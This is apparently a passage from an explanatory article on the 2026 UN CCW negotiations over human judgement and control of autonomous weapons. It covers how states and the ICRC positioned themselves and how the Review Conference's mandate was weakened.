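Israel wanted to remove the condition. In its view, people can exercise judgement through system design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. It argued that IHL requires a lawful outcome but not a human determination for each use. Sri Lanka objected to the word "indirectly", which it called a "critical legal loophole" that would dilute control into "pre-mission programming or remote oversight".

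Norway took a position between these two. It said that a determination before activation can be enough but is not always, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could make such a determination in good faith and then have no further obligation, whether or not it could restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. For example, a careful officer whose radio is jammed may be unable to stop the weapon.

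Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, but that if the law calls for a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

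In the example of the cancelled air raid, the officer's judgement at 05:00 could have been sufficient under the 1 September version, even after the air force called off the raid that justified it. Under Norway's version, the officer must make a new judgement after the cancellation and needs some way to send it to the munition. Norway's version is the more convincing reading of Article 57, because the duty of constant care continues after launch. But no state can guarantee a working radio link in war, and Norway's version does not settle what the officer must do if the enemy jams it.

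To address Ireland's worry that a long time may pass between a human judgement and the strike, the United States suggested a measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". In its view, the law always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. It does not always require intervention after launch, because that is sometimes impossible. The American position therefore accepts that control before use can suffice, but only when later intervention is not feasible.

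States also disagreed about the order of the words. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" because "human judgment and control" could suggest that someone continuously controls the weapon. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine can control itself. Britain liked the broader phrase because some useful controls are not human. On that view, a timer that disarms the munition at 06:00 is a measure of control, and the human judgment lies in deciding to set it. The final report kept the new order, with "control" first.

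On the last day, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its understanding, the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The statement does not bind other states, but Norway, Pakistan, China, Bulgaria, Denmark and Ecuador had all said much the same about constant control. The ICRC had also accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself, because the requirement is for people to control its effects in a specific attack.

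States broadly accept that nobody has to steer or watch an autonomous weapon all the time. They have not agreed that people may make all their judgments before launch. Ecuador said that a prior human evaluation is not sufficient on its own, while Israel's proposal would have allowed it to be.

### Limits on use: duties or examples?

Under the December draft, states were to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out on its own. A separate clause would restrict use to a defined perimeter and to military objects. By 1 September the chair had removed the reference to the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed this, while Norway, Nigeria, Ireland and the ICRC wanted the reference restored.

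The change makes no difference to the munition over the road, which can strike only once, but it could matter a great deal for a drone with 20 small missiles. Norway argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a certain number of strikes is a practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended. If the drone mistakes a tractor for a launcher, a limit of two strikes gives an officer a chance to notice before it attacks a third vehicle, whereas without a limit it may attack every vehicle on the farm. The chair's text still referred to the scale of the operation, which Norway accepted would in principle cover the number of strikes.

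Delegations also disagreed about whether such limits are compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum baseline and pointed out that they are already loose, since the text sets no maximum area or time. Australia, Canada and Israel saw them as a list of measures from which states choose according to the circumstances. The chair's introductory wording avoided both "must" and "may", which Norway called "quite clever". This wording gives an officer little guidance on whether a three-hour search is allowed.

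Another clause covers weapons that alter their own missions. Türkiye reads it as allowing a munition to choose its own route or protect itself within parameters that someone has approved. An AI agent that added fuel lorries to its list of targets would presumably need human permission. Belgium pointed out that the clause did not specify which human, so an employee of the manufacturer, far from the battlefield, might approve the change. Belgium wanted a person operating the system to decide.

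### Where the main military powers stand

The American rule is older than the GGE. Under a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012, designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force (quoted in Miller, *Command Responsibility*, 2021). The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, and Sari still cites that version in 2026. The directive does not fix a level of judgement or a time for exercising it, so a decision at activation can satisfy it. It is also a requirement about design, so it seems odd that design disappeared from the UN report. American diplomats have consistently preferred "judgment" to "control". In 2025 they told the GGE that human control was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

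Britain's touch-point scheme spreads control over a weapon's whole life. In September 2026, Britain said that focusing too narrowly on one point in that life risks missing important kinds of control. But it also tied those controls to the human judgements about an attack's effects that Article 57 requires, so safeguards without such a judgement would not meet the British position.

In a 2022 working paper, China distinguished between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, operate without human control for their entire mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Many weapons fit neither description. For example, a munition may attack only what fits a narrow profile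 and not learn during its mission, but nobody can suspend it if the enemy jams its radio. And if a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, an army could avoid the label by adding a way to stop the weapon.

At the GGE in 2026, China called human control the core issue but supported text saying that it need not be constant. It wanted the text to mention limits on types of targets but not on duration or area. It also asked that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". These proposals place much of the control at the programming stage and are hard to reconcile with a promise that people can suspend a weapon at any time.

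Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It thinks autonomous weapons may reduce harm. Russia's position permits almost any division of work between programmers and operators that the state concerned accepts.

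### What supporters of a treaty want

By the end of the September session, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55 per cent). In November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure. Jurist describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so the two counts measure slightly different things.

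A state can support a treaty without requiring a person to control every strike directly. Belgium, which belongs to a group of seven states leading the effort to secure a treaty, said that "human judgment and control" was already a retreat from the "meaningful human control" it had first sought. It still accepted that control need not be direct, but opposed letting it become merely technical or procedural.

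The ICRC has proposed the most developed set of treaty rules, and set out what it considers the critical elements in a working paper by the ICRC (2026) published shortly before the September session. It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow others only within limits:

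- They could attack only military objectives by nature.
- Users would have to restrict the duration, the area and the number of strikes.
- Users could deploy them only where civilians and civilian objects are absent.
- People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, with narrow exceptions for weapons that neutralise themselves.

The package gives advance decisions a large role, since people must fix most of these limits before launch. It also relies on supervision and does not let either one replace the other. The officer's munition would meet the first limit, because the launcher is military by nature, and could meet the second. It would fail the third as long as people live beside the road. An army whose enemy moves through inhabited country would therefore lose a useful weapon, which helps to explain why military powers resist the package.

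The ICRC asked the GGE in September to restore an earlier reference to military objectives by nature. Some of the ICRC's proposals restate duties that it finds in IHL, such as the duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, but it did not claim that all of them are already law. The proposed ban on targeting people would be a new rule that states would have to choose to adopt.

### What the Review Conference decided

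The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A majority supported the proposal, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording weakened. His account favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but the sequence is clear enough. By Thursday evening the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday it became a "framework protocol", then a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate,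 by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

The GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL already covers these weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

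States now have a deadline and an agreed description of the weapons, neither of which they had in 2019. But the mandate lost the words "prohibitions and restrictions", so it does not commit them to ruling out any weapon or use. It also leaves the argument over indirect control as it was in September. The drafters could require a means of intervention whenever people might need to reassess an attack, or they could accept a sound judgement at activation as sufficient. They could turn limits on area and time into duties or leave them as examples. The September report allows any of these outcomes, because the GGE recommended it to the conference "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

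Any state can block the result in 2028 as well. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. They could turn to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. Its resolution 80/57 reaffirms that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but it is much harder to agree on when a human has to judge. States could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty could set stricter rules on supervision than the CCW is likely to produce, but it would not bind Russia, the United States or any other country that stayed out.
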